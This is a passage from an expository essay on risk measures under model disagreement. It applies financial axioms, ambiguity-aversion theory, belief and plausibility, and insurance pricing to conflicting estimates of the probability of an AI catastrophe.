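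*The Epistemic Risk of Risk* (2026) tests a threshold under rival models in a financial example. A bank has an ES limit of 100, and its ES is 112 under its current model and 96 under a challenger. The conclusion that the bank is over its limit is not robust, because it fails under the challenger. In the AI example, the project is below a 1% threshold under the sceptical model and 25 times over it under the concerned one, so neither conclusion is robust.

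The threshold also makes the outer VaR easier to understand. Requiring it to be at most t at 90% confidence means requiring that the models above the threshold have no more than 10% of the weight. How far above the threshold their estimates are makes no difference. With a weight of exactly 10% on the concerned model, the project passes whether that model puts the risk at 2% or at 90%. It passes here even though the plain average, 2.6%, is well over the limit.

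Restating the measure this way solves some of the problems that follow and leaves others as they were.

### Monotonicity

Monotonicity is the axiom that transfers most easily. If one project is at least as dangerous as another under every model, its superposed figure is at least as high. The proof doesn't depend on measuring risk in money, so the axiom also holds for probabilities.

But a measure can satisfy monotonicity and still be of little use. ES over the worst 1% is L both for a project with a 2% chance of catastrophe and for one with a 90% chance. For one loss of fixed size, a tail measure adds no information to the probability and discards some. Using the probability as the inner measure avoids this, and all the caution then comes from the outer layer.

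### Can capital offset extinction?

Cash invariance assumes that the money set aside will still be available when the loss occurs and that someone will be there to receive it.

Nagaraj and Lee argue that capital works only if the loss is in the same unit as the capital, a dollar of capital offsets a dollar of loss wherever the loss arises, and money paid later can repair the loss. The harm they study often fails all three conditions, because nobody can take back leaked data and there is no exchange rate between an exposed customer record and a breach of the rules. Extinction is the extreme case of a loss that money cannot repair later.

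Mathematicians have weakened the axiom for less drastic cases. *Cash Sub-additive Risk Measures and Interest Rate Ambiguity* (2007), by El Karoui and Ravanelli, allows today's reserves and tomorrow's losses to be in different units, for instance because future interest rates are unknown. Under their weaker axiom, cash subadditivity, an extra dollar lowers the requirement by at most a dollar. *Beyond cash-additive risk measures* (2012) shows that even this weaker axiom can fail when the reserve can lose its value. A tail measure that covers the worst 1% of cases is not cash-subadditive if the reserve is at risk with a probability above 1%.

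An AI catastrophe is a case of this kind, since it would destroy the reserve along with everything else. Suppose a developer sets aside an amount c that becomes worthless only if the catastrophe happens. Under the concerned model, ES over the worst 1% stays at L however large c is. Under the sceptical model it is 0.1L − 0.9c, because the worst 1% is made up of 0.1% of cases with a catastrophe and 0.9% without one, in which the reserve keeps its value but isn't needed. This ES reaches zero when c is a ninth of L, so the developer would meet the requirement with money that is worthless in the one event it was meant to cover.

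When risk is measured as a probability, there is no capital to hold, so the question changes from how much capital a project needs to what would make it less dangerous. Cash subtracts the same amount from the risk under every model, but a precaution can't take a full percentage point off the sceptical model's 0.1%. It more plausibly removes some fraction of the risk. If it halves the probability under every model, S also halves, because the outer measure is positively homogeneous. If it works only on the problems that the concerned model predicts, cutting that model's 25% to 5% and leaving the sceptical model's 0.1% unchanged, the average falls from 12.55% to 2.55%.

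Nagaraj and Lee's risk measure gives the set of all combinations of safeguards that would make an AI agent acceptable to use, instead of an amount of capital. They distinguish three kinds of safeguard: human review, the ability to undo an action, and prevention, which makes the action impossible. They assume that review and undoing have no effect on an irreversible action, and then prove that no amount of either can compensate for too little prevention. The result depends mostly on that assumption. For extinction, only the part about review is in doubt, because review might stop such an action in time but nothing could undo it.

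So the restated measure keeps the arithmetic of cash invariance, which the margin S − p⁰ relies on, but not the protection. A regulator can use the margin as grounds for refusing a project and cannot spend it afterwards. (A disaster that left most people alive would be different, because capital could still compensate survivors.)

### Does the loss scale?

Under positive homogeneity, doubling a position doubles the capital it needs. This doubling has no meaning for extinction, which can happen only once. The axiom still applies to a change of units, so the worst case across models is about twice the average whether L is measured in dollars or in lives.

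The probability of catastrophe grows with the size of the activity. If a developer runs two independent projects like the one in the example, the probability almost doubles under the sceptical model, from 0.1% to 0.1999%, but rises by a factor of only 1.75 under the concerned model, from 25% to 43.75%. With ten such projects, the probabilities are about 1% and 94%. Because the probability grows at a different rate under each model, even the ratio between the two changes with the number of projects, from 250 for one to about 95 for ten.

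Nagaraj and Lee also drop this axiom, but for the opposite reason. They expect the harm from deployed agents to grow faster than the number of agents once there are more actions than human reviewers can check and the agents' areas of access overlap. Both effects could be present, and either would make the axiom wrong.

A probability threshold needs no assumption about scale, but it needs a clear scope. A limit of 0.1% per system permits a total risk of about 9.5% across a hundred independent systems. In one of Nagaraj and Lee's simulations, human review alone reduces the chance of an irreversible event to 0.066% per customer session, which is below their limit of 0.1%. At a million sessions a year, that is 660 such events. For extinction, the only scope that makes sense is the total risk from all projects over a stated period.

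### What could diversify it?

Subadditivity holds in probability units under every model, because the chance that at least one of two projects causes the catastrophe is at most the sum of their separate chances. It also holds for the superposed figure if the outer measure is monotone and subadditive. Outer ES and the worst case meet both conditions, but outer VaR does not.

This makes it possible to divide a risk budget. If ten projects each have a superposed figure of at most 0.1%, the figure for all ten together is at most 1%, however their failures are related. The restatement helps here because the sum bounds a quantity that regulators can limit. *CENTRY* proposes budgets for the separate components of one AI system. Budgets across developers would use the same inequality, but every developer would need to use the same model set and weights.

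Subadditivity was meant to describe the benefit of diversification, but that benefit does not carry over to extinction risk. If either of two projects can cause extinction, the success of one does not offset the failure of the other, so the combined risk is never lower than that of the more dangerous project.

Dependence even works the other way round. Under the concerned model, two independent projects have a 43.75% chance of catastrophe between them. If both rely on the same design and would succeed or fail together, the chance is only 25%. In finance, shared causes are what makes a portfolio dangerous, and that holds for ordinary harm from AI too. Nagaraj and Lee calculate how much protection each agent in a simulated fleet needs against recoverable financial losses, at the 99% level:

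| Fleet | Requirement per agent |
|---|---|
| One agent | $2,245 |
| 256 independent agents | $153 |
| 256 agents built on the same AI model | $782 |

The numbers are illustrative, but one would expect the pattern, because independence spreads out small losses and also creates more separate chances of a loss that only has to happen once.

Diversifying safeguards can help even where exposure cannot be diversified, but only if the safeguards do not share a flaw. Checking that requires evidence on joint failures, which *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (2026) notes is missing even for commercial AI services. Too few shared failures have occurred to estimate how strongly extreme losses tend to occur together, so insurers have to use data from cloud outages and faulty software updates instead.

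### Which positions have model-free prices?

Cont either excludes pricing models that disagree with the market prices of heavily traded options or penalises them for the difference. No instrument provides a similar check on estimates of extinction risk. Nobody would be alive to collect on a contract that pays $100 if humanity dies out. A contract that pays $100 in 2100 if humanity survives has the same payoff as a plain bond in every outcome where a holder is alive to be paid, so its price relative to the bond's should not depend on how likely the buyer thinks extinction is.

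Without benchmark instruments, every penalty in Cont's formula is zero, so models that put the probability of catastrophe at 0.001, 0.25 and 0.9 all count in full. Benchmark prices also fix the scale of the measure, because model uncertainty about a traded option may not exceed its bid-ask spread. Cont points out that ordinary coherent measures have no such scale, since any positive multiple of a coherent measure satisfies most of the same axioms.

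In probability units, the range cannot exceed 1, so the measure can no longer grow without limit. This supplies only part of the missing constraint, because nothing fixes the measure's value between 0 and 1.

Cont's other source of certainty, a hedge that works whichever model is right, does have a rough equivalent. A project that does not go ahead adds no risk under any model. Neither does an AI system whose makers have removed its means of causing the catastrophe, if they have correctly identified those means. A model could be wrong about whether they have.

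### Who sets the range?

Cont thought that choosing the set of models was less difficult for options than in macroeconomics, because traders had agreed on standard models for each kind of asset. Forecasters of AI catastrophe have no such agreement, so in practice whoever chooses the forecasters determines the range of estimates.

A formula can make this choice look more objective than it is. *Model Doubt, Risk Aversion, and the Threshold for Trading* (2026) describes an investor who starts with one reference model and treats every model within a chosen "doubt radius" as plausible, where relative entropy measures the distance. Applied to a reference probability of 0.1%, the method gives these worst cases:

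| Doubt radius | Highest plausible probability |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | about 4% |
| 0.5 | about 13% |
| 1.17 | 25% |

A sceptic who allowed a radius of 1.17 units around the reference model would reach the concerned group's estimate. An investor can at least ask which radius past data would support, but for AI, people would have to choose the radius by looking at the estimates that different radii give.

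The effect of adding one extreme model depends heavily on its direction. A third forecaster who says 90% raises the worst case from 25% to 90% and the range from 24.9 to 89.9 percentage points. One who says one in a billion leaves the worst case unchanged and widens the range by only a tenth of a point. On a logarithmic scale, the sceptic has the larger effect. The highest estimate was originally 250 times the lowest. Adding the sceptic raises that ratio to 250 million, while adding the pessimist raises it only to 900. Whether to subtract or divide the estimates is a convention, yet it determines which extreme forecasts affect the result most.

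If the forecaster who says 90% has a weight of 1% and the other two share the rest equally, the average rises from 12.55% to only 13.3%. *Optimal robust comonotonic risk sharing under operational constraints* (2026) designs reinsurance for the worst case across several models of natural catastrophes. In that paper, a single climate scenario receives all the weight as long as the government's share of the cover is small, and that scenario roughly doubles the marginal value of public cover. As the government's share grows, another scenario starts to matter. In the two-model example, the other model can start to matter only if a precaution changes the order of the models, because the concerned model is the worst for every project.

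A threshold limits the effect of an extreme model but doesn't determine who may propose one. If the limit is 1%, a worst-case rule stops the project whether a model's estimate is 2% or 90%. Forecasters therefore gain nothing by exaggerating an estimate that is already above the limit, but any one of them can stop the project.

### If all the models share an error

Jokhadze's requirement that agreement means no model risk is the hardest to accept here. Suppose the sceptical and concerned models both omit a route to catastrophe that has a 5% chance of happening independently of the others. Correcting the omission raises the sceptical figure from 0.1% to 5.1% and the concerned figure from 25% to 28.75%. The average rises by more than four percentage points. But the range, which is supposed to measure model risk, falls from 24.9 to 23.7 points, even though both models were wrong.

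Converting to probability units doesn't change this. Neither does using a threshold with a margin, if the margin depends only on disagreement between the models, because that margin is zero when every model gives the same estimate.

Lohn's three numbers do better in one respect, because they can show ignorance that forecasters share. Two forecasters who both hold [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] agree on a probability of 25%, so the range is zero, but each still reports that almost everything relevant is unknown. This works only if they are aware of their ignorance, and people who share a mistaken assumption may not be. Combining such reports is also harder than averaging. If the sceptical and concerned groups both claim to have no ignorance, and an analyst treats them as independent, Dempster's rule, a standard one, gives a combined probability of 0.03%, which is lower than either group's estimate.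 Yager's rule counts their conflict as ignorance and gives a risk anywhere from 0.025% to 25%. Lohn acknowledges that the results can be strange and that no rule is always best.

The more direct repair is to drop the axiom and require a minimum margin however closely the models agree. The size of this margin can be estimated roughly from the chance that the reasoning shared by all the models is wrong. If that chance is 5%, and the risk of catastrophe would then be 2%, the minimum margin is about 0.1 percentage points. This is as large as the sceptical group's estimate of the risk itself, and it would apply to a project even if every model's estimate were zero.

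## Deciding when the weights on models are unknown

A minimum margin allows for mistakes that every model shares. A charge for disagreement between the models, on top of the average risk, needs an argument of its own, which runs as follows:

1. Credible models give different probabilities of catastrophe.
2. No set of weights on those models is well supported.
3. A decision-maker may reasonably dislike the spread itself, apart from its effect on the average.

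Nobody has a good way to weight the forecasters who are concerned about AI against those who are sceptical. A follower of Savage would answer that we might as well write down weights anyway, because anyone who chooses consistently between risky options behaves as if they had them.

The argument also has a weakness. An average needs weights, so if no weights are well supported, nobody can say how much of a charge exceeds the average. The charge can then only be defined as an addition to whichever benchmark the decision-maker happens to use. Whether even that charge is justified depends on whether it is reasonable to dislike the spread, a dislike economists call ambiguity aversion.

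### Ellsberg's urn

The usual evidence for ambiguity aversion is a thought experiment that Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961. *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* (Al-Najjar and Weinstein, 2008) uses a version with an urn of 120 balls. Forty are black, and the other 80 are red or yellow in an unknown ratio. Each of four bets pays $10 if a ball drawn at random has a winning colour. The table's last two columns give illustrative values under the two rules below.

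| Winning colours | Chance of winning | Maxmin value | Smooth value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 1/3 | $3.33 | $3.33 |
| Red | 0 to 2/3 | $0 | $1.67 |
| Black or yellow | 1/3 to 1 | $3.33 | $6.22 |
| Red or yellow | 2/3 | $6.67 | $6.67 |

Ellsberg argued that a sensible person could prefer a bet on black to a bet on red, and also prefer a bet on red or yellow to a bet on black or yellow. No single set of probabilities fits both choices. The first implies that black is more likely than red. The second implies that red is more likely than black, since yellow wins either way. Both preferred bets have known odds.

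Experiments have generally found that most people choose this way, and in their survey of the literature, Machina and Siniscalchi (2013) call ambiguity aversion ubiquitous in the real world. But some experiments have found that most people prefer the unknown odds when they stand to lose money instead of winning it. This makes it harder to base a charge for catastrophe on how people actually choose, since a catastrophe is a loss.

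Gilboa and Schmeidler proposed the best-known rule that fits Ellsberg's choices in 1989. Their maxmin rule replaces the single probability distribution with a set C, and values a bet f by its worst expected utility over that set:

V(f) = min over P in C of E_P[u(f)]

For the urn, C contains every distribution that gives black a third and divides the other two thirds between red and yellow. The worst case for a bet on red is an urn with no red balls, so the rule values that bet at zero. With u equal to the money won, the rule gives the values in the third column and reproduces both choices. The rule needs no weights, but it treats models the same way the worst-case measure does, so it is equally sensitive to one extreme member of the set.

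The smooth model of Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji, from 2005, is less severe. Fadina and colleagues write it as

V(f) = φ⁻¹( ∫ φ( u⁻¹(E_P[u(f)]) ) dμ(P) )

The inner part, u⁻¹(E_P[u(f)]), is the certain sum that would be as good as the bet if P were the right distribution. The formula then values these sums like prizes in a second lottery, with φ as the utility function and the weights μ as the probabilities. If φ is more curved than u, the person dislikes doubt about the distribution more than ordinary randomness. In the last column of the table, u is the money won, φ is the square root function, and μ gives equal weight to an urn with no red balls and one with no yellow balls. If φ and u are the same function, the formula reduces to expected utility under the mixture distribution, as the nested entropic measure did when its two parameters were equal.

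The smooth model can produce a moderate charge for AI catastrophe. If the two estimates of 0.1% and 25% have equal weights, and the outer function averages the squares of the probabilities and then takes the square root, the result is 17.7%, about five percentage points above the plain average. But this calculation uses the weights μ, and the argument for the charge assumed that nobody could justify such weights, so anyone who accepts that premise is left with maxmin.

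### The expected-utility objection

Al-Najjar and Weinstein argue that Ellsberg's choices look reasonable only because the urn involves a single decision. Over a series of decisions, the same preferences lead to behaviour that most economists would call irrational, such as letting sunk costs affect later choices.

Suppose a person can pay a fee for a ticket that wins $10 if the ball is yellow. Somebody then draws a ball and announces whether it is yellow. If it is not, the person chooses between betting on black and betting on red. Someone who did not buy the ticket was choosing between "black" and "red" from the start, and prefers black. Someone who did buy it was choosing between "black or yellow" and "red or yellow", and prefers red. But by the time they bet, the ticket is worthless and the fee is gone whichever color they choose. Two people with the same information and the same options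 therefore bet differently because one of them bought a losing ticket.

The person could avoid this by reconsidering after the announcement. Once they know the ball is not yellow, the chance of black lies between a third and 1, and the chance of red between 0 and two thirds. Under maxmin, they now prefer black whether or not they bought the ticket. But the ticket holder had planned to bet on red, so reconsidering makes them reverse their plan.

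If they foresee the reversal, they will pay to avoid information. With the ticket in hand, a commitment to red is worth $6.67, while hearing the announcement and switching to black is worth $3.33, so they would pay up to $3.33 not to be told whether the ball is yellow. If they don't foresee the reversal, they can end up with a worse bet than one they could have had for free. For example, they might choose the bet on red or yellow, then pay $1 to swap red for black when they hear that the ball is not yellow. This leaves them with the bet on black or yellow, minus $1 whenever the ball is not yellow.

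Decisions about AI also come in sequence. A regulator that follows maxmin could have reason to refuse a safety test because it expects that seeing the result would lead it to abandon a good plan.

Defenders of ambiguity aversion can deal with people reversing their plans after news by assuming that people commit themselves to their plans, by changing the rule for updating beliefs, or by allowing only kinds of news that cause no reversals. Al-Najjar and Weinstein reply that beliefs should change only in response to facts. If an updating rule also depends on the person's tastes or original plan, they think it no longer describes beliefs.

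The objection shows that maxmin works badly for anyone who makes a series of decisions, but it doesn't supply the missing weights. A regulator that picks a weight of 50% because it has to pick something will make consistent decisions, but they may all be bad. Al-Najjar and Weinstein later accept in *Rejoinder* (2009) that Bayesian methods do not explain what makes beliefs reasonable or how people should form them. In *Ambiguity and the Bayesian Paradigm*, Gilboa and Marinacci (2011) survey the alternatives for beliefs that no single prior can express.

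Al-Najjar and Weinstein also suggest that people make Ellsberg's choices out of habit. In ordinary life, somebody who offers a bet at unknown odds often knows the odds or can change them, so it is sensible to be wary. People stay wary in laboratory experiments, where nobody is rigging the urn and wariness is a mistake.

This explanation strengthens the case for a charge in one common situation, when a developer supplies the risk estimate for its own project. The developer knows more than the regulator and gains from a low figure, so caution about unknown odds is a response to its incentives and doesn't require a particular dislike of such odds. The explanation doesn't support a charge for honest disagreement between forecasters who have nothing to gain.

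Someone who cares only about expected values can still have a reason to care about the spread between estimates if there is a chance to learn before acting. Suppose a project's benefit is worth 5% of the loss L, and the two estimates again have equal weights. The average risk is 12.55%, so the project should not go ahead. But if research could show which estimate was right, there would be a 50% chance that the lower one, 0.1%, would prove right and the project could proceed with a net gain of 4.9% of L. The research is therefore worth up to 2.45% of L. If both groups had said 12.55%, the research would be worth nothing. The spread is thus a reason to pay for research and to delay irreversible steps, which is different from adding a margin to the estimate.

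### When waiting is also risky

Ambiguity aversion favours caution about new technology only if the alternative has better-known risks. The risks of delaying an AI project also have unknown probabilities. Delay could leave people exposed to a disease that the project would have helped to cure, or let a less careful developer finish first.

In this invented example, two models give the chance of a catastrophe from any cause:

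| Option | Model A | Model B | Equal-weight average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go ahead | 1% | 5% | 3% | 5% |
| Wait, if its risk is well known | 3.5% | 3.5% | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| Wait, if its risk is uncertain | 0.5% | 6.5% | 3.5% | 6.5% |

Building the AI system has a slightly lower average risk than waiting in both versions. Under maxmin, the decision-maker waits when the risk of waiting is well known and builds when it is not. The average risk of waiting is the same in both versions, so the extra uncertainty alone changes the decision from waiting to building.

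A regulator that penalizes model disagreement only when a developer wants to act is treating the risk of waiting as known. That may be right for extinction, if the other threats to humanity over the next few years are small and fairly well understood. But the regulator has to argue for this separately, because aversion to ambiguity doesn't show how large or well understood those threats are.

### The worst case within a set distance

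Maxmin requires a decision about which distributions to consider. One option is to use the doubt radius from the previous section, which admits every model within a chosen distance of a benchmark. Glasserman and Xu (2014) use it to find the largest error in a risk estimate that a plausible deviation from the benchmark could cause. They also warn that choosing the best-looking portfolio amplifies the effect of model error. A bank that picks the portfolio with the lowest estimated risk is likely to pick one whose risk its model understates, and a regulator that picked the safest-looking AI project would have the same problem.

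The usual measure of distance is relative entropy. If the benchmark gives outcome x a probability p(x) and the alternative gives it q(x), then

D(Q, P) = Σ q(x) log[ q(x) / p(x) ]

It is zero when the two agree and grows as the alternative puts more probability where the benchmark put little. If the distance may not exceed a radius r, the distribution with the highest expected loss is

q(x) = p(x) e^{θL(x)} / E_P[e^{θL}]

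with θ chosen so that D(Q, P) = r. Every probability is multiplied by a factor that rises exponentially with the loss, then rescaled so that the total is 1.

For the earlier base model's table of losses, a radius of 0.1 raises the chance of the $100 million loss from 1% to 7.8% and the average loss from $2.2 million to $9.4 million. Breuer and Csiszar (2013), in *Measuring Model Risk*, propose the highest expected loss within such a radius as the measure of model risk, and give formulas for relative entropy and several other distances. This measure applies the maxmin rule, with the set C containing every model inside the radius.

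With enough data, a bank can choose the radius statistically. If its table has four possible losses and it has 250 days of observations, a standard large-sample approximation gives a radius of about 0.016 at 95% confidence. The worst-case average loss is then $4.5 million. The radius shrinks as the bank collects more data, because fewer alternatives remain compatible with the data.

For AI catastrophe, no data can set the radius, and its effect also depends on the starting estimate. Moving from the sceptics' 0.1% to the concerned group's 25% takes a radius of 1.17, but moving the other way takes only 0.28, because relative entropy is not symmetric. A regulator that applied a radius of 1.17 to both groups, believing it to be a neutral standard of doubt, would therefore get a worst case of 25% for the sceptics and 96% for the concerned group.

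The choice of distance also matters. An alternative to relative entropy is the chi-squared distance, defined here as half the average squared proportional change in the probabilities. The two are almost equal for small changes. But starting from a probability of 0.1% with a radius of 0.1, the chi-squared distance allows at most 1.5%, while relative entropy allows about 4%.

When losses have no upper limit, a poor choice of distance can make the worst case meaningless. *Constructing Uncertainty Sets for Robust Risk Measures* (Jin, Laeven and colleagues, 2024) shows that with relative entropy, the worst-case ES is infinite for a log-normal or Student's t benchmark, however small the radius. This happens because an alternative distribution can add a tiny chance of an enormous loss while barely increasing the relative entropy. A distance that caps how many times larger any probability may become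 is too restrictive, since it excludes every distribution with a heavier tail than the benchmark's, and those are often the ones a bank most needs to guard against.

Jin and colleagues recommend designing the distance to suit both the risk measure and the benchmark. For example, with a log-normal benchmark, a family of polynomial distances keeps the worst-case ES finite, but not the worst-case entropic risk. Their method is useful when the bank knows roughly how the benchmark's tail behaves. The worst case for a single catastrophe of fixed size L can't exceed L, so infinite values aren't a problem there, but they would be in any estimate of how much damage AI might do.

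Like the reweightings behind ES, a finite radius cannot add a route to catastrophe that the benchmark left out, because under relative entropy and most other common distances, any model that includes that route is infinitely far from the benchmark.

### Rules that take the model set as an input

Most risk measures take the set of models as fixed. Fadina and colleagues treat it as an input because, in practice, it changes as often as the portfolio does. Their generalised risk measure, Ψ(L | M), is a function of the loss L and the model set M. It is meant for a regulator who writes the rule once, knowing that banks will later choose their own positions and, if they pass backtests, their own models.

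This allows axioms about what should happen when the set changes. One is uncertainty aversion, and only the worst case satisfies it together with the two other conditions given in the previous section. To prove this, let s be the highest figure that any model in M gives for L. Extra models never lower the figure, so Ψ(L | M) is at least as high as each model's figure, and therefore at least s. A certain loss of s is at least as risky as L under every model, so Ψ(L | M) cannot exceed the risk of that certain loss, which is s.

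The other two conditions in the proof are mild, so uncertainty aversion deserves the most scrutiny. The axiom creates a bad incentive when the party that pays the charge also chooses the models. Leaving a model out can never raise the figure, so a bank gains by omitting the most alarming one. Backtests restrain banks to some extent, but a developer estimating the chance of an AI catastrophe faces no such test, so a regulator would need to prescribe a minimum set of models. Averaging creates the opposite incentive, to add models, because a developer can dilute an alarming model with several mild ones.

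Fadina and colleagues offer another axiom, ambiguity sensitivity, which does not require assuming the worst case. Suppose a manager mixes the distributions of two analysts. The risk under the mixture must be at least the weighted average of the risks the analysts would report separately. If both analysts give an event the same probability, mixing must leave the risk of that event unchanged. Together with a few standard conditions, this axiom implies subadditivity, which ES has and VaR lacks. It therefore gives a reason to prefer ES based on disagreement about models rather than on diversification. It also means that the measured risk does not increase when analysts agree on a wrong probability.

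Some financial rules already use worst cases without weights, and *Scenario-based Risk Evaluation* (Wang and Ziegel, 2018) describes two examples. Under the Basel rules it discusses, a bank calculates ES with data from the most severe 12-month period in a history that goes back at least to 2007. This is a maximum over many one-year models, and nobody has to estimate how likely each year is to recur. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange sets the deposits that traders must pay by taking a portfolio's largest loss over a list of hypothetical scenarios. In both cases the rule defines the set, using past years or a published list, so a bank or trader cannot leave out a bad year or scenario.

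The Basel rules also compromise between a model and a worst case. Banks do not know how far losses on shares, currencies and other classes of risk will coincide. They calculate ES once with their own assumptions about this and once as if all the classes did badly together, then average the two figures. The Basel Committee chose this equal weighting without making any claim about the probability of either case. An AI regulator could also set such a weight, and would have to defend it as policy.

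A method that needs no weights is still exposed to model error. Bignozzi and Tsanakas (2016), in *Model uncertainty in risk capital measurement*, point out that the choice of candidate models can itself be a source of error. They treat a capital estimate as random, because a different sample of past losses would have produced a different figure, and calculate how much extra capital makes up for this. In one simulation, a bank that estimates its 99% VaR directly from past losses, without assuming any model, needs extra capital equal to 6.5% of the true VaR if it has 100 observations and 1.7% if it has 500. Worst-case methods also left substantial model uncertainty. Bayesian averaging over several models removed part of it, so weights are useful where data can support them.

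### Belief and plausibility

Lohn proposes leaving out the weights and reporting how much the forecaster does not know. His example is a six-sided die with only three faces visible, one with a star and two blank. The task is to estimate the chance that the next roll shows a star.

- **Probability.** One visible face in three has a star, so a reasonable estimate is 1/3.
- **Belief.** Only one face in six is known to have a star. The evidence in favour therefore supports a figure of 1/6.
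- **Plausibility.** Two faces are known to be blank, and any of the other four could have a star, which gives 4/6.

Belief measures the evidence for an outcome, and plausibility is one minus the evidence against it. The gap between them, here 3/6, is ignorance. If someone showed the die's other faces, the gap would close and all three numbers would be equal.

A maxmin decision-maker would use belief and plausibility to value bets on this die. A bet that wins $60 on a star is worth $10 to them, because the worst possibility is that the hidden faces are all blank. A bet that loses $60 on a star is as bad as a certain loss of $40, because the worst possibility is that the hidden faces all have stars. Someone using the probability of 1/3 would value the first bet at a gain of $20 and the second at a loss of $20.

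The distinction could show what two forecasters of AI catastrophe disagree about. Lohn points out that the sceptical and concerned groups could have the same belief in a catastrophe, 0.0005, even though their probabilities are 250 times apart. In that case, the sceptics would think they had strong evidence against a catastrophe, while the concerned group would think that almost nothing was known. To settle that dispute, they would need to examine the reasons for thinking a catastrophe won't happen, rather than gather more evidence on how it might. Nobody asked either group about its ignorance, so this is only one possible reading of their numbers.

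Combining several forecasters' estimates is much harder. Lohn imagines two experts who put the chance of catastrophe at 15% and 20%. The combined estimate depends on what the remaining 85% and 80% mean.

If the remaining 0.85 and 0.80 stand for ignorance, neither expert has any evidence against a catastrophe, so its plausibility is 1. The combined belief in a catastrophe is 1 − 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.32, which is higher than either expert's own figure (0.15 and 0.20).

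If two experts assign 0.15 and 0.20 to a catastrophe, and the remaining 0.85 and 0.80 count as evidence against it, multiplying their figures gives 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03 for agreement that it will happen and 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68 for agreement that it will not. The other 0.29 is conflict. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and rescales the rest, so belief in a catastrophe is 0.03 / 0.71 = 0.042. Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance, so belief stays at 0.03.

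Lohn also considers an analyst who thinks each expert is only 30% reliable and moves the other 70% to ignorance before combining them. The full set of results is:

| Meaning of the remainder | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Dempster or Yager | 0.32 | 1 |
| Evidence against | Dempster | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| Evidence against | Yager | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| Evidence against, 30% reliable | Dempster | 0.078 | 0.58 |
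| Evidence against, 30% reliable | Yager | 0.076 | 0.59 |
| Evidence against, 30% reliable | Logarithmic pooling | 0.052 | 0.75 |

The same pair of estimates can produce a belief of 0.03 or 0.32, depending on the rule used to combine them. Logarithmic pooling, in the last row, is for experts who have read the same evidence but interpret it differently. The other two rules assume that each expert brings independent evidence, which is doubtful for people who have followed the same public debate about AI.

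Dempster's rule combines expert estimates of 15% and 20% into a probability of 4.2%, which may seem odd. The rule gives the same answer here as a Bayesian calculation that starts at 50%, so each estimate counts as evidence that a catastrophe is less likely than that. Using the rule therefore still involves choosing a starting point. If the calculation had started at 10%, both estimates would have counted as evidence for a catastrophe, and the combined probability would have been 28%.

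Lohn acknowledges that his proposal has limits beyond the sometimes strange results of the combination rules. Once an analyst has combined conflicting experts, belief and plausibility may no longer be lower and upper bounds on a probability. They are also as hard to obtain from experts as probabilities are, since both are "attempts to quantify the unknowable". The new numbers could be less accurate, because analysts have had more practice at calibrating probabilities, or more accurate, if it is easier to judge an expert's reliability than the truth of the expert's claims. Lohn mainly wants clearer communication, so he recommends only that policymakers keep asking for a probability and also ask how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it will not.

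A regulator could not decide what to do from the answers alone. With a limit of 1%, a rule based on belief would allow a project if either group's belief were 0.0005. A rule based on plausibility would block nearly anything poorly studied, and would equally rule out waiting if the dangers of delay were as poorly understood.

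## Charging for model uncertainty in AI insurance and safety rules

Lohn suggests that policymakers ask how strong the evidence is on each side, but an insurer eventually has to quote a price. Part of that price can be a charge for not knowing which model is right, which the customer pays in return for a promise of compensation. A safety rule would instead account for this uncertainty by making the developer delay or add safeguards, and the people at risk would get a smaller chance of disaster rather than money.

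### What goes into a premium

Suppose an insurer offers a company $100 million of cover against one kind of damage by its AI systems. One model puts the annual chance of a full claim at 0.5%, another puts it at 4%, and the insurer gives them equal weight. An illustrative premium, before expenses and profit, could look like this:

| Part of the premium | Calculation | $ million |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | average probability of 2.25% × 100 | 2.25 |
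| Cost of capital | 10% return on 20 of extra capital | 2.00 |
| Ambiguity loading | expected loss under the worse model (4.00) minus the average (2.25) | 1.75 |
| Total | | 6.00 |

The loading equals model ES over the worst half of the model weight, with the weighted average as benchmark.

An insurer can have a reason to charge a loading for model uncertainty even if it isn't averse to ambiguity. Suppose it sells 1,000 such policies of $1 million each. It should expect about 5 claims a year under the first model and 40 under the second, and chance would normally move either total by only a few claims. If it collected enough to cover the average of 22.5 claims, it would have enough for 17.5 more claims than expected under the first model and 17.5 fewer than expected under the second. Adding customers would not help, because the same model is wrong for all of them. But an insurer that sets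 its capital using the mixture distribution for the whole portfolio has already allowed for this risk, so a separate loading would charge for it twice.

### What underwriters charge for vague probabilities

Kunreuther, Meszaros and colleagues (1995), in *Ambiguity and Underwriter Decision Processes*, sent a questionnaire to 896 American underwriters and received 171 replies from 43 companies. They asked what premium, excluding expenses and profit, the underwriters would charge to insure a factory against earthquake damage. In one version of the question, the underwriters knew both the probability and the size of the loss. In the others, the probability, the size of the loss, or both were vague.

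For an earthquake with a 0.5% chance of causing a $1 million loss, a vague probability raised the underwriters' average quote by 28%, a vague loss raised it by 19%, and both together raised it by 77%. In the other earthquake versions, with probabilities up to 1% and losses up to $10 million, vagueness about both raised it by between 43% and 59%. Only a fifth of the underwriters replied, and none of them risked losing a real customer by quoting too much.

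A later experiment is closer to the situation with AI. In *Is Imprecise Knowledge Better than Conflicting Expertise?*, Cabantous, Hilton and colleagues (2011) asked American insurers to price risks whose probabilities were uncertain in one of two ways. Either the experts agreed on a range of probabilities, or each group of experts gave a different precise figure. The insurers charged more in both cases than for a known probability. For floods and hurricanes they tended to charge most when the experts disagreed, whereas for house fires they charged more when the experts agreed on a range.

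Forecasts of AI catastrophe resemble the hurricane case because experts openly disagree about a disaster that would affect many people at once. Insurers would therefore probably add a loading to their premiums, but experiments on insurers' pricing cannot show what they should charge.

### How catastrophe insurers blend rival models

No insurer has enough hurricanes in its own records to price coverage for the worst ones, so insurers license simulation models from specialist firms such as Verisk and Moody's. A model simulates thousands of years of storms and calculates the damage to the buildings the insurer covers in each year.

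When two models disagree, an insurer can pool their simulated years, for instance taking 60% from one and 40% from the other, which produces the mixture distribution. Alternatively, it can average the two models' losses at each level of rarity, such as the loss exceeded on average once a century in each model. This average is called the model-weighted VaR. In the earlier three-model example, pooling gave $10 million and averaging gave $6 million, so choosing pooling over averaging can raise the capital by two thirds.

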